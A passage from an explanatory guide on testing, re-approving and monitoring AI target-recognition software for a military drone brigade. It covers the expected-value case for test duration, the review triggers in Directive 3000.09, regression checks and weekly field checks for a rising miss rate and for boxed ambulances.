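| 3 | 14% | 1.4 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 4% | 0.4 | 2.0 |

With operators checking, the first month of tests is worth the loss of three lives, but a second month at the same loss is not. If the system is linked directly to the guns, the team should test for four months. If the team finds a fault, it repairs the software and starts again with new estimates, because the repaired version may have other faults.

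The numbers are invented, and real ones would be rough guesses, but they show what the two sides disagree about. With d at 50 per cent and H at 20, a month of testing is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above 30 per cent. An officer who wants to leave now and a tester who wants another month can argue about whether the chance is that high, and check how often similar software has had such a fault.

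Using the software in a limited way while testing continues reduces the harm from delay. If the brigade uses the boxes only where a second person checks them, it might already save two of the three lives a month. Each further month of testing would then mean one avoidable death, so the second and third months become worthwhile. This assumes the second person would catch the fault, which the team also has to test.

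The team should apply the rule to whole test plans as well as to single months. A trial in snow, for example, may need a month to arrange and another to run. The first month prevents no deaths on its own, so it fails the rule. But if the two months together have a 90 per cent chance of finding the fault, they prevent 7.2 deaths on average, while the delay causes six.

The end of useful testing also doesn't mean that the system is good enough. Suppose a different program would save one life a month during a six-month deployment, but still had a 25 per cent chance of a fault that would kill 40 people. More tests may not find the fault, but the commander still shouldn't field the program, because it would save six lives and kill ten people on average.

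The calculation also can't override the law. An army may not field a weapon that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, even if it expects the weapon to save more lives among its own troops than it takes among civilians. Within the law, the commander still has to decide whose harm to count. If the commander counted only harm to the brigade's soldiers, preventing a strike on an ambulance would have no value in the calculation, which would nearly always favour speed.

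### Changes that end an approval

Under Directive 3000.09, a modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. The drone's team can use much the same list. Most changes undermine only part of the evidence, so the case should show in advance which tests to repeat:

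| Change | Evidence that no longer applies | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| New software | All results for the old version, including the runs of 299 scenes | Reruns the recorded scenes, then stages new ones |
| New theatre | Results that depend on terrain, weather and local vehicles | Revises the list of conditions and films the new ones |
| New target set | Results for finding and naming vehicles | Tests the new targets and the civilian vehicles that resemble them |
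| New enemy measure | Miss rates and any estimate of the overall failure rate | Restages the measure and warns operators at once |
| New way of using the boxes | Results from trials with operators | Repeats those trials with the new workload |

A computer can rerun all 2,100 recorded scenes in an afternoon. If the new version misses tanks that the old one found, the developers have to explain why before anyone flies it. But they may have used those scenes to make the repair, so success on them is weak evidence of how the new version will do on others. The team still has to stage new scenes to test any claim it wants to keep making.

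The word "substantially" could let many small changes avoid a review. Suppose each monthly update misses one in 50 of the tanks that the previous version found and finds no new ones. Each loss looks minor, but after a year the software finds over a fifth fewer tanks. The team should compare every update with both the previous version and the one the commander approved.

Testers need to know when the software has changed so they can test it again. Under NSPM-11, contracts or other means must prevent a company from materially modifying an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A Pentagon instruction in force since September 2026 also requires software teams to record which AI models, versions and important datasets they used to write or test code. When AI writes a change to a safety-critical function, a person has to review and approve it, according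 to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The brigade can also check for changes itself by running the same 100 recorded scenes every week. If the software is set up to give repeatable results, any difference in the boxes means something has changed, even if nobody announced it.

### Watching for change in the field

The enemy and the surroundings can change while the software stays the same, so the brigade also has to keep measuring how well the software works. Suppose it missed 10 tanks in 100 during its trials. Each week, reviewers pick 20 tanks whose position they know from another source and count how many the software missed. They raise an alarm if it missed five or more. If the miss rate hasn't changed, they will raise a false alarm about once in 23 weeks. If a new kind of camouflage net raises the miss rate to 40 per cent, the first weekly check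 has a 95 per cent chance of catching the change.

A smaller change takes longer to find. If the miss rate doubles to 20 per cent, the check has only a 37 per cent chance of raising the alarm in any week. Reviewers could lower the threshold to four misses, but that would cause a false alarm about every seven or eight weeks, and a brigade that gets too many will start to ignore them. They could instead check more tanks, if they can find another source that shows where the tanks were.

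The approval should set out what happens after an alarm. The commander can have operators search all the footage again, or switch off the boxes in the affected conditions, on the same day. Neither step requires a new test, but turning the boxes back on should. The developers can send a repaired version in days, but the team should keep the old version ready in case the repair makes something else worse.

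The software draws boxes around ambulances so rarely that a sample of 20 would probably miss the error. The brigade should save the footage behind every report that led to an attack and have someone who did not make the report examine it. One confirmed case of a boxed ambulance should be enough to suspend the approval while the team finds out why it happened, whatever the average rate. Reports from hospitals and aid groups can reveal mistaken strikes that the drone's records show as successes, so the brigade needs a way to get those reports to the people who test the software.
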